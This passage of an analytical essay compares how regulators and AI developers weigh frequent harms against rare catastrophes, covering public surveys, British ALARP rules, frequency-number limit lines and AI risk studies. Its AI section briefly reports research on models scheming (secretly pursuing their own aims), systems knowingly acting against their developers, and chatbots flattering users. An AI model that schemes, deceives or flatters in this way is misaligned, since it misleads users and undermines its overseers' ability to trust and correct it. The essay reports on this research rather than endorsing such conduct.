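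The weighting also substantially increases expected deaths. If the remedies are the same as in the earlier calculation, and spending makes C less likely rather than less deadly, the authority would treat C as a danger as large as F. It would spend about $4.9 million on each and $300,000 on S. This would leave about 18 expected deaths a year, compared with 12 when each death counts once.

These figures depend on treating F as 100 separate accidents. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe by the bunching of deaths but don't say whether the deaths must share a cause, a place or a moment. If faults in a single device caused F's 100 deaths, someone could argue that those deaths are also bunched and deserve extra weight.

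### What people choose in surveys

An authority might justify the extra weight by saying that the public wants it. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. But Rheinberger and Treich list 19 survey results, the latest from 2012, on how people choose when lives are at stake. In 13 of them, people tended to accept the more catastrophic option. In three, people tended to avoid it, and the other three were mixed.

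Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Twenty per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23 per cent wanted to concentrate on large accidents.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott had found the opposite in 1982, in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*. They asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified member of a group and an independent risk for every member. With a group of 100, each person's risk was 1 in 100, so there was one expected death either way. Of 118 people, 100 accepted the certain death. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question with 53 people, 42 preferred the independent risks, which carried about a 37 per cent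 chance of no deaths and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. Neither result is much evidence about C, because the choice was between one death and probably no more than a few.

The two other findings of aversion came from unusual settings. In one study, the respondents were 22 senior French administrators, whose responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers. In the other, people said what they would pay to reduce the risks of generating electricity, including the risk of a nuclear accident that could kill thousands. People often dread nuclear accidents and feel they have no control over them. Rheinberger studied road accidents, which are familiar and seem easier to control, and found that people gave less weight to each death when many died together. By his estimate, they treated an accident with 100 deaths as about as bad as 48 separate deaths.

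One explanation for such answers is that people become numb to large numbers, so saving a given number of lives seems less important to them when more people are at risk. This may explain why people don't give extra weight to large disasters, but it doesn't justify giving their victims less weight. Someone who feels much the same about 900 deaths and 1,000 deaths would still agree that 100 more people died in the second case.

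The wording of a question also strongly affects people's choices. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 per cent of people chose the certain result when the outcomes were given as lives saved, but 78 per cent chose the gamble when the same outcomes were given as deaths. James Druckman later gave people both descriptions at once, and 43 per cent chose the certain result. An official could therefore win public support for either policy by choosing the wording.

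People also dislike putting some at greater risk than others. Keller and Sarin asked how to share a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 per cent risk of death. Double doses for the 50 people in the north would lower their risk to 5 per cent but leave those in the south at 15 per cent. Both options had ten expected deaths, but 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

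Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small for anyone to notice. The participants were almost certainly choosing the fairer option. When Keller and Sarin asked them which option was fairer, their answers matched their choices almost perfectly. At least one of the 13 findings of acceptance is therefore about equality.

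Blame may also matter. Some participants in Rheinberger's research said that a planner should be held responsible for many small accidents, but that a rare large one was a random event. People who think this way may regard repeated accidents as worse because they suggest negligence.

Together, the surveys give an authority little support for claiming that the public wants large disasters to count for more, but they also don't show that the public wants C to count for less. All the questions were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths.

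### Sunstein's case for extra weight

Cass Sunstein compares three problems, each with 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, an even chance of 400 deaths, and the certain loss of 200 people. Rheinberger and Treich report that he would deal with the one-in-a-million chance first. He thinks that losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. He also worries that officials might put this problem last, because people tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

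That worry supports counting the disaster's full expected harm, which would rank it equal to the other two problems. To rank it higher, Sunstein needs his claim about the loss itself. It might be worse for people to die together, or the deaths might lead to further losses, such as the collapse of the economy and government.

Economists who model climate catastrophes often treat society as if it were one person deciding how much to consume. Such a person has good reason to give large losses extra weight, because she gives up luxuries first and necessities last. On one common assumption, losing half of one's consumption is about 69 times as bad as losing 1 per cent, rather than 50 times. This reasoning works for income but not for lives, because the hundredth person to die in a disaster loses as much as the first, and no single person bears all 100 losses.

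A case with no further losses would be a fairer test of whether bunching matters in itself. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, describe four passengers on a sinking boat with a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that two passengers live and two die, or he can let all four board, with an even chance that the lifeboat sinks and everyone dies. Each passenger has a 50 per cent chance of surviving either way.

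Someone who wants to avoid catastrophe will draw lots, someone who thinks it fairer to share a common fate will let everyone board, and someone who cares only about expected deaths will be indifferent. If it were plainly worse for people to die together, letting everyone board should be clearly wrong, but nothing in the case makes it so.

It is much easier to say whether bunching is bad once deaths affect other people. Stefánsson supposes that Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village that would struggle to replace them. If losing both would lead to three more deaths, a coin toss that kills both or neither has 2.5 expected deaths, while one that kills exactly one of them still has one. An official who minimizes expected deaths will therefore choose the second toss, without needing a rule that gives bunched deaths extra weight.

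Further losses can also make it better for deaths to come together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75 per cent chance that all will live and a 25 per cent chance that all will die. Each person's risk is the same either way, but flying together almost removes the prospect of bereavement. Schelling thought society should encourage the family to take the same plane. The US President and Vice President travel separately because the country would suffer a special loss if both died. Applying a general weight to deaths that come together would lead to the wrong choice in one of these cases, whereas counting the further losses leads to the right choice in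 both.

### What a full count would include

Disasters on the scale of C or larger can cause harm far beyond the first deaths. Survivors may lose hospitals, food supplies and work. Disasters can also destroy the institutions that normally limit the damage. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that courts would still be working after a large asteroid struck, or that the Maldives could fully insure against the loss of their islands to the sea. A firm that causes a disaster may not have enough money to compensate the victims. Stefánsson observes that such disruption often makes a loss catastrophic. He adds that Keeney's definition is plausible only if "fatality" covers other losses too, perhaps everything that affects people's welfare.

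Even if the disaster never happens, people may be harmed by worrying about it for years. Mehrez and Gafni (1990), in *Resource allocation, equity and public risk*, compare a disaster that could strike at any time with a danger that kills a smaller number of people every year. Each person's yearly risk of death is the same in both cases. In their model, a person's preference between the two depends partly on the length of the period, how she values the present against the future, and how anxiety affects her. A full count of harm would include this anxiety for both C and S, but members of S have much more reason to worry about their own deaths.

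An authority can include such losses without changing the value it places on a life. Suppose C would kill 100,000 people at once, and the damage to hospitals and supplies would kill 50,000 more over the following years. C's expected harm would then be 15 deaths a year instead of ten, and the best division of the $10 million would give C about $2.3 million instead of $1.8 million.

For C to match the expected harm of F, the further losses would have to be as bad as 900,000 deaths, or nine deaths for each person killed at the start. The 1.2 rule gives C as much weight as F without any evidence that the losses would be that large. Stating the estimate of further losses lets experts dispute it. They might find it absurd for an explosion in one city but reasonable for a disaster that destroyed most of the country's food supply.

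Sunstein's conclusion is plausible on this approach. The deaths of two thirds of a country's population would probably leave the survivors without much of what they depend on, while 200 deaths spread across the country would not. The unlikely disaster would therefore have the largest expected harm, even though all three problems have the same expected number of deaths. The same reasoning gives much less support for adding weight to the Kaprun fire, which was terrible for the victims' families but did not threaten Austria's ability to function.

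Analysts often can't estimate these losses well, so an authority might use a multiplier as a rough substitute. That would be reasonable if the multiplier reflected the kind of disaster as well as the number of deaths, since losing every doctor in a region may do more lasting damage than losing the same number of tourists. The authority would also have to drop the multiplier for any loss it had estimated directly, to avoid counting that loss twice.

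Extinction is the hardest case, because it would leave no survivors to suffer the further losses. Posner valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, by multiplying a population of 12 billion by $28 million per life. He chose an unusually high value per life to reflect the horror of everyone dying. Others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider even that sum far too small. If the lives of people who would otherwise have been born later also count, the loss could be many times larger than the deaths of everyone alive at the time. An official who leaves those lives out has to explain why they don't matter. Including them removes the need to give each death extra weight for happening at the same time as the others.

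## How do safety regulators weigh frequent accidents against rare disasters?

Safety regulators have to set limits that firms can follow, whatever weight a disaster deserves in theory. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) caps the risk to any one person. Below that cap, firms must compare the costs of reducing risk further with the benefits. HSE has a separate limit for industrial accidents that kill many people at once.

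### A ceiling on risk, and a cost test below it

HSE sets a ceiling on risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. Barring exceptional reasons, it treats a higher risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Between the ceiling and the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million, a firm may run a risk only if it keeps that risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE says it judges risks above the ceiling on equity, and risks below it mainly by comparing costs with benefits.

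The ceiling rarely affects decisions about real workplaces. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,000 in construction. These averages can hide a few people in much greater danger, so inspectors consider a hypothetical person at the greatest risk.

Most decisions depend on what is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The employer may refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a sacrifice slightly greater than the benefit does not justify refusal.

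The courts have never put a number on "grossly". HSE's nuclear inspectors start from factors that HSE gave to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, uses a factor of at least 1 or 2 for risks that are nearly acceptable and at least 10 for risks at the upper limit of what is tolerable.

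With a benchmark of £1 million for preventing a death, a firm might have to spend up to £2 million per death averted among people who are fairly safe, and up to £10 million among people close to the risk limit. This gives extra weight to people at high risk even before they reach the limit. It also makes the limit less arbitrary, because a person with a risk of 1 in 11,000 has nearly as strong a claim to protection as one with a risk of 1 in 9,000.

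Firms can't use these calculations to avoid established good practice. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the firm must fit one even if people use the machine only briefly. According to HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, its ALARP guidance is for unusual work, where good practice doesn't yet exist, and for places where a disaster could happen.

Cost can also affect how much risk HSE accepts for different households. It advises against most new housing where the risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year, but the limit for people who already live near a plant is ten times higher. Refusing permission for a new house costs much less than making an existing plant safer. Two neighbours with equal claims to protection may therefore be treated differently because one house was built first.

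### What a chemical plant should spend

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the case of a plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year and will operate for 25 years. The values below are from 2003.

| Harm if the plant explodes | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
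| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |

Removing the danger is worth about £9,300. The most the firm might have to spend is this value multiplied by a factor. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely, so the firm might have to spend up to about £93,000. The firm would have to justify using a smaller factor.

Each death in this table counts once, in proportion to its probability. But HSE chooses a high factor because the explosion would harm so many people, which adds a premium for size. If 20 workers instead used separate machines, each with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing its user, every worker would face the same risk as in the explosion, and the expected number of deaths would be the same. Yet an inspector might apply a factor of 2 to the machines, so the firm would have to spend at most £13,400 to prevent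 those deaths, compared with £67,000 for the explosion.

The result also depends on an estimate that nobody can check against experience. If the true chance of an explosion is 1 in 10,000, the firm should spend up to £930,000. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and expects firms to test whether their conclusions would still hold with such errors.

An authority with a fixed safety budget would save fewer people if it paid ten times its usual price to save some of them. But the money a private firm saves by refusing a safeguard won't necessarily protect anyone else. The gross disproportion test makes the firm that creates a danger pay to reduce it, mostly at the expense of its owners and customers. This defence of the test is weaker when taxpayers fund the project, since the government could have spent the money on safety elsewhere.

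The gross disproportion test is now being challenged in the nuclear industry. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that a government-commissioned review in 2025 proposed replacing it with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. The review drew on *Quantum v Baker*, where a judgment called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) also recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. If "proportionate" meant that costs could never exceed benefits, the chemical firm would have to spend up to £9,300 instead of £93,000. But the proposed test could still require more spending where the risk is high.

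In its plan, *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, the government promises to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. The nuclear regulator is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety, and nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected publication date.

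### Frequency-number curves

A limit on individual risk can miss a disaster that is unlikely to kill any particular person. To find such dangers, engineers estimate how often per year a site could have an accident that kills at least N people, where N is one, ten, 100 and so on. They plot this frequency, F, against N on logarithmic scales. Regulators draw a limit line on the same chart, and a site fails if its curve rises above the line at any point.

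A straight line on this chart has the formula

F = k / Nᵃ

where k sets the height of the line and −a is its slope. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times larger must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer.

HSE's 2001 framework gives only one point on such a line. It treats a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. This British limit rests on a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames. The figure comes from studies of the installations there. Parliament discussed the risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

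HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites, extended this point into a line with a slope of −1, which makes k equal to 50/5,000, or 0.01. A site exactly on the line would have about 0.023 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill 10 to 99 people, and about the same number from accidents that kill 100 to 999. The line is only roughly neutral about accident size, because the total expected deaths it allows still rise with the size of the largest possible accident.

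The Netherlands has used a steeper guide value for chemical sites, with a slope of −2.

| Deaths in one accident | British line, highest yearly frequency | Dutch guide value, highest yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch value is 100 times stricter for accidents with 10 deaths and 10,000 times stricter for accidents with 1,000. Local authorities could depart from it if they gave reasons, but the limit on individual risk, 1 in a million a year for homes, was binding. A planning law that took effect in January 2024 shifted the emphasis towards mapped areas around hazardous sites, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could endanger people indoors.

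If C were an explosion at a single chemical complex, the British line would allow it once in 10 million years. C's chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is a thousand times too high, even though each resident's risk of 1 in a million is within the individual limit. HSE warns, however, that the line may not be valid for very different disasters, such as floods from a burst dam.

A limit line can also reject the safer of two sites. Suppose one site has a 1 in 4,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills exactly 50 people, and no other danger. It fails the British limit, although its expected deaths are only 0.0125 a year. Another site that lies exactly on the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000 passes, although its expected deaths are about 0.075 a year, six times as many.

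This happens because the regulator judges each site by the worst point on its curve. Rheinberger and Treich cite a proof by Evans and Verlander that following such a limit amounts to a minimax rule, which chooses the option whose worst point is least bad. They object that these limits have little theoretical basis. A regulator could instead weight each possible accident by its size and probability, add up the results and compare the total with a limit. That avoids judging a site by a single point, but the regulator still has to choose the weights.

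Limits for single sites also don't account for the number of sites. If 100 sites in a country each just met the British limit, an accident with at least 50 deaths would happen about once every 50 years on average.

### Farmer's line

The British nuclear engineer F. R. Farmer introduced this kind of chart in 1967. He wanted to judge possible nuclear power station sites by the probability and size of a radioactive release, instead of by a fixed distance from towns. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer’s risk aversion*, explains that Farmer first drew a line of equal risk with a slope of −1, along which the expected release stays the same. He then proposed a steeper line for actual use.

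Momal represents it with the formula

value of risk = p^0.66 × x

where p is the probability of a release and x is its size. For the value to stay the same when x is ten times larger, p must be about 33 times smaller. Farmer's line therefore has a slope of about −1.5, midway between the British and Dutch ones. But his chart showed the amount of radioactivity released, and the number of deaths also depends on where the wind carries it and how many people live there.

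Momal's formula gives extra weight to low probability. A release with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts for about ten times its expected harm, and one with a 1 in a million chance for about a hundred times. As a result, making an accident ten times less likely reduces its weighted harm by a factor of less than five. Like a cut-off for small risks, the formula also gives results that depend on how analysts describe the danger. If they divide one possible accident into ten equally likely causes, the total more than doubles.

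To test whether safety professionals share Farmer's attitude, Momal collected 37 questionnaires from staff at IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute where he worked. He asked how much less likely an accident would have to become for them to feel that the risk had fallen by half, or to a tenth. Most answers implied more aversion to rare accidents than expected value would justify, especially for a very severe accident. But the answers are weak evidence of what the staff valued, because the staff found the questions extremely hard and many seem to have applied a simple formula, such as squaring the number in the question.

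### Why spend more on rail than on roads?

Attitudes to disasters also affect spending on transport. Automatic train protection brakes a train if the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a red signal. British Rail estimated in 1994 that installing it across the network would cost about £14 million for each death prevented. The benchmark for road safety was about £1 million in 2001 prices. If road schemes were available at that price, the money needed to prevent one death on the railway could have prevented about 14 on the roads. The government did not require the full system, but people demanded it again after a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999.

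Comparisons like this often lead people to call existing safety spending irrational. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff accepts that quantified risk assessment can show how to reduce more risk with the same resources, but he thinks its current forms are inadequate. Critics say risk assessment leaves out "societal concern", the public reaction that a danger can cause beyond its direct harm. Blame, dread and trust are possible reasons for this concern.

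Passengers can do nothing about a faulty signal, and they can easily blame the company that should have maintained it. Two surveys about rail safety found that people value preventing deaths caused by a railway failure more than preventing deaths caused by an adult's own irresponsible behaviour. They did not place significantly more value on preventing a death in an accident that killed several people. This suggests that people care more about fault than the size of the accident. But fault doesn't neatly separate rail from road, since a pedestrian killed by a speeding driver is as blameless as a passenger killed in a train crash.

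Dread is easier to include in a calculation, because fear is itself a harm. Suppose train protection would prevent two deaths a year at £14 million each, on a network with a billion passenger journeys a year. The extra cost above the road benchmark would be £26 million a year, or 2.6p a journey. Passengers might well pay that much to feel safer. The railway would need evidence that passengers fear crashes and that the new system would reassure them, and it would have to count road users' fears in the same way.

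Loss of trust can lead to more deaths if people stop using trains after a crash and drive instead, since driving is more dangerous. Expensive safeguards can have the same effect by raising fares. HSE doesn't expect a railway operator to consider whether higher fares will lead people to drive, because the operator can't control that choice, but it thinks the government may properly do so. An official responsible for both rail and road therefore has a reason to compare the two that a railway company doesn't have.

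HSE has sometimes acted on public concern about low risks. In 1993, four young people died in a canoeing accident in Lyme Bay. Britain then introduced licences for providers of certain adventure activities, a form of control it normally reserves for activities that could endanger many people. The past risk of death was low, but public consultation showed support for the new rules. The public may reasonably expect particular care from organisations that look after other people's children. That expectation does not depend on how many people might die at once, so a steeper limit line would represent it poorly.

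### The case against size-weighted limits

Steep limits direct money away from the places where it would save the most people. Suppose one site has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills 1,000. At each site, the expected toll is one death per 10,000 years. The British line would permit both risks. The smaller accident also just meets the Dutch guide value, but the larger one is a hundred times too frequent. A regulator enforcing the Dutch value would demand improvements only at the second site, even if the same money would prevent twice as many expected deaths at the first.

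Regulators have given several reasons for treating large accidents more strictly. HSE holds that society considers some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely. It also notes that people rely on regulators for reassurance, and that a railway disaster can make a danger politically unacceptable even if the risk to each passenger is low. These are reasons to consider the public's reaction, but they don't show how steep the line should be. Most of the surveys in Rheinberger and Treich's review found no aversion to large accidents.

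A better reason for strictness is that estimates for very rare accidents are less reliable. Engineers have records of leaks and small fires, but few or none of explosions that kill 1,000 people. A steeper line adds a margin for error where they know least. However, it also holds a well-understood danger to the same strict limit as a poorly understood one that could kill as many people. Regulators would deal with the uncertainty more directly by requiring a larger margin where the evidence is weaker.

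In its guidance for major hazard sites, HSE moved away from explicitly weighting accidents by size, citing recent research that questioned the practice. It told inspectors to base their judgements on the expected number of deaths instead. HSE also said that it did not enforce improvements when the only concern was the number of people who might die together. It expected firms to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and larger improvements could wait until firms replaced old plants. HSE has since withdrawn that guidance but still publishes the 2001 framework, with its limit on accidents that could kill 50 or more people.

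## How is safety effort in AI divided between common and rare failures?

Companies that build AI systems also have to divide their safety effort between frequent and rare failures, but they have fewer agreed standards than chemical plants or railways do. Their systems sometimes give people wrong, biased or abusive answers. Many researchers also fear that more capable systems could help someone build a weapon or escape human control.

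A few published figures cover safety effort as a whole. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety took about 6 per cent of the research computing power at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in one week of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to controlling AI far more capable than people. Researchers led by Yoshua Bengio have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

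One week at one company is a small sample, and a pledge or a proposal doesn't show what anyone spent. None of the three figures compares work on common failures with work on rare ones. That comparison would be hard even with full access to a company's accounts, because much of the work serves both purposes. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. An engineer who improves the filtering of that text reduces a common harm and a rare one, so someone would have to decide how to divide her salary between them.

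Organisation charts don't show how effort is divided either. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a council that reviews the company's projects against its general AI principles, and a separate AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The company evidently gives the two kinds of work separate attention, but it could do that with almost any division of money and staff.

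### Should AI safety mean preventing catastrophes?

People in AI safety disagree about whether the field includes common harms at all. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that it includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased hiring decision or a terrorist attack. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often work with a narrower one. For example, an influential 2021 paper emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks" in its definition of machine learning safety research, where "long-tail" roughly means catastrophic.

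The narrower definition affects who gets funding, which papers conferences accept and whom governments consult. If the field exists to prevent future catastrophes, a project on present harms starts at a disadvantage, however much good it would do. Researchers on such a project can qualify only by arguing that their results will carry over to more powerful systems. If two teams ran almost the same experiment, only the one that added this argument would count as doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that companies could talk about distant disasters while resisting effective rules for the products they sell now.

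They compare three imaginary research communities. One chooses projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, one considers only future catastrophes, and one considers only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm, because each of the others automatically excludes some useful projects. They suspect that work on catastrophes would not prevent more harm than the alternatives, but if it did, the first community would still put it first.

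This is expected-harm reasoning applied to research, and it is hard to fault as long as the community can judge what each project will achieve. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that technical work is much easier to assess when it concerns systems that already exist. A funder who compares a tested filter for abusive language with an untested method for controlling a future system may choose the filter because its benefit is easier to demonstrate, even if the other project is worth more. A community devoted to preventing catastrophes partly protects against that bias. A funder could get the same protection by reserving part of its budget for work that is hard to measure, without declaring everything else outside the field.

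The argument also gives small groups no special protection. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want bias and privacy to be weighed against catastrophes on their merits, and a harm to 1,000 people may still get lower priority, as it does under the marginal rule. Someone who objects to bias because it treats people unequally needs a further argument for prioritizing it.

### Why developers plan separately for severe harm

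Developers can't learn from catastrophes by trial and error, which gives them a practical reason to treat catastrophes separately. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's version of this reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. For most risks, they recommend an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which a company releases a product in stages, watches for problems through monitoring and incident reports, and then adds safeguards against the problems it finds. Safeguards designed too early may reduce a technology's benefits without making it safer.

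Waiting for evidence is unacceptable if the first failure could be a disaster. Manhattan Project scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation. Shah and colleagues therefore want precautions against severe harm, which they define as an incident that significantly harms humanity. They leave the exact threshold to society but exclude any harm that happens regularly. A fatal self-driving car crash would not count, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes.

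They say they limit their paper to severe risks because these need different methods, and that other risks are also important. So they aren't claiming that the regular harms they exclude deserve less money. F could never be severe under this definition, although it has ten times the expected deaths of C.

Researchers who take precautions have to choose safeguards before they know much about the danger, so some of their work will turn out to be unnecessary or impossible to use. Shah and colleagues reduce this waste by concentrating on dangers that could arise from abilities they can already foresee, and leaving more speculative ones for later. They also focus on misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. They leave out harm that AI systems cause by mistake, because they expect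 ordinary testing and staged release to make severe harm of this kind much less likely.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that safety cases for the most advanced AI often focus on catastrophes. One influential proposal covers only harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. This excludes, for example, the psychological harm that a chatbot may do by flattering its users and agreeing with whatever they believe.

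Feakins and colleagues doubt that such a threshold makes sense for an engineer looking for faults. If training gives a system a slightly wrong goal, the fault is the same whether it leads to a few bad answers or to a disaster, and nobody may know in advance which will follow. Engineers who record the fault only once they can foresee thousands of deaths may miss the chance to correct it while it is still doing minor damage. However, the safety case that Feakins and colleagues sketch also has as its main claim that the system will not lead to a catastrophe.

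They also discuss the problem of tiny chances of enormous losses, which is worst if the end of humanity counts as an infinite loss. They suggest ALARP, the rule that HSE applies, as a remedy. But if the loss were infinite, no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to reducing its probability, so the developer could never stop trying to reduce it. The rule works only if someone first puts a finite value on the loss, and then multiplying the loss by its probability works too.

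### A low rate among hundreds of millions of people

Some AI systems have so many users that even a tiny failure rate causes many failures, as with the device behind the deaths in F. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users who each send it 20 messages a week. If one reply in a million is seriously harmful, users will receive 10,000 seriously harmful replies every week.

The company is unlikely to find this fault before release. If testers examine 10,000 replies, they have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure. They would need to examine about three million to have a 95 per cent chance. After release, the fault occurs more than a thousand times a day. This is a good argument for observing and mitigating, provided someone recognises and reports the failures.

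The number of vulnerable people who use a system differs from the number it harms. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's weekly users, or 500,000 people, mention thoughts of suicide. Most of them would have had those thoughts without the chatbot, and some may find it helpful. If it responds badly to 2 per cent of them, 10,000 people get a dangerous reply that week, and halving that rate would spare 5,000. The company would still need to know how many of those 5,000 would have come to harm. It also couldn't multiply the weekly figure by 52 to get the number of people affected in a year, because many of the same people would come back.

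Large numbers matter in the same way for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A new training method reduced the measured risk from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. But an agent that schemed in 0.5 per cent of tasks in ordinary use and did a million tasks a day would still scheme 5,000 times a day. Most of those attempts might do no damage, but one in the wrong place could be very serious, so the same fault can cause both common failures and rare catastrophes.

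Some researchers use records of past failures to decide which harms need attention first. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of harm using a public collection of AI incidents. It orders levels of severity without assigning numbers to them, because people often disagree about the numbers. Even the curators of one incident database have rated the severity of the same event differently. This method ranks political and physical harms as the most urgent.

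It is easier to agree on a ranking of harms by severity than on a numerical value for each harm, but a ranking is less useful for dividing a budget. It may place a wrongful accusation of fraud above an offensive advertisement without showing whether one such accusation is worse than a thousand such advertisements, and theories of aggregation disagree about comparisons of that kind. A database of incidents also contains only failures that have happened and been reported, so it omits catastrophes that have never occurred and may omit failures that affect small communities.

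### What 272 experts expected

For dangers without a record, researchers have to rely on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

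The experts considered 24 types of risk, including discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, unemployment, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

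They did this for two futures, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | If nothing changes | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
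| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

If nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with five if practical efforts were made. Two of these five were environmental harm, at 12 per cent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 per cent. No risk fell below 5 per cent.

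These figures do not imply that some catastrophe is almost certain. With 18 risks at 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if they could only happen together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, but they expect the risks to be correlated. For example, competition might lead a developer to release dangerous capabilities too early, which might result in a cyberattack that would appear under three headings.

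The study's catastrophes also include unemployment and false information, which would probably do their damage through millions of separate losses rather than a rare, sudden disaster. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Common harms can therefore add up to a catastrophe, and a company that neglected such a harm because it was common would be neglecting a catastrophic risk.

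The word "catastrophe" covers very different amounts of harm in different studies.

| Source | Smallest catastrophe or severe harm |
|---|---|
| Safety-case proposal described by Feakins and colleagues | Thousands of deaths or billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion |
| Forecasting tournament cited by Saeri and colleagues | 800 million deaths |
| Shah and colleagues | Significant harm to humanity, with no number |

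C would kill 100,000 people, so it would be a catastrophe by the first standard but not by the second, unless it also did enough financial or other damage. We can't compare probabilities from different studies without allowing for such differences in definition. Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, far below the figures in the Delphi study, but they were judging a much larger disaster.

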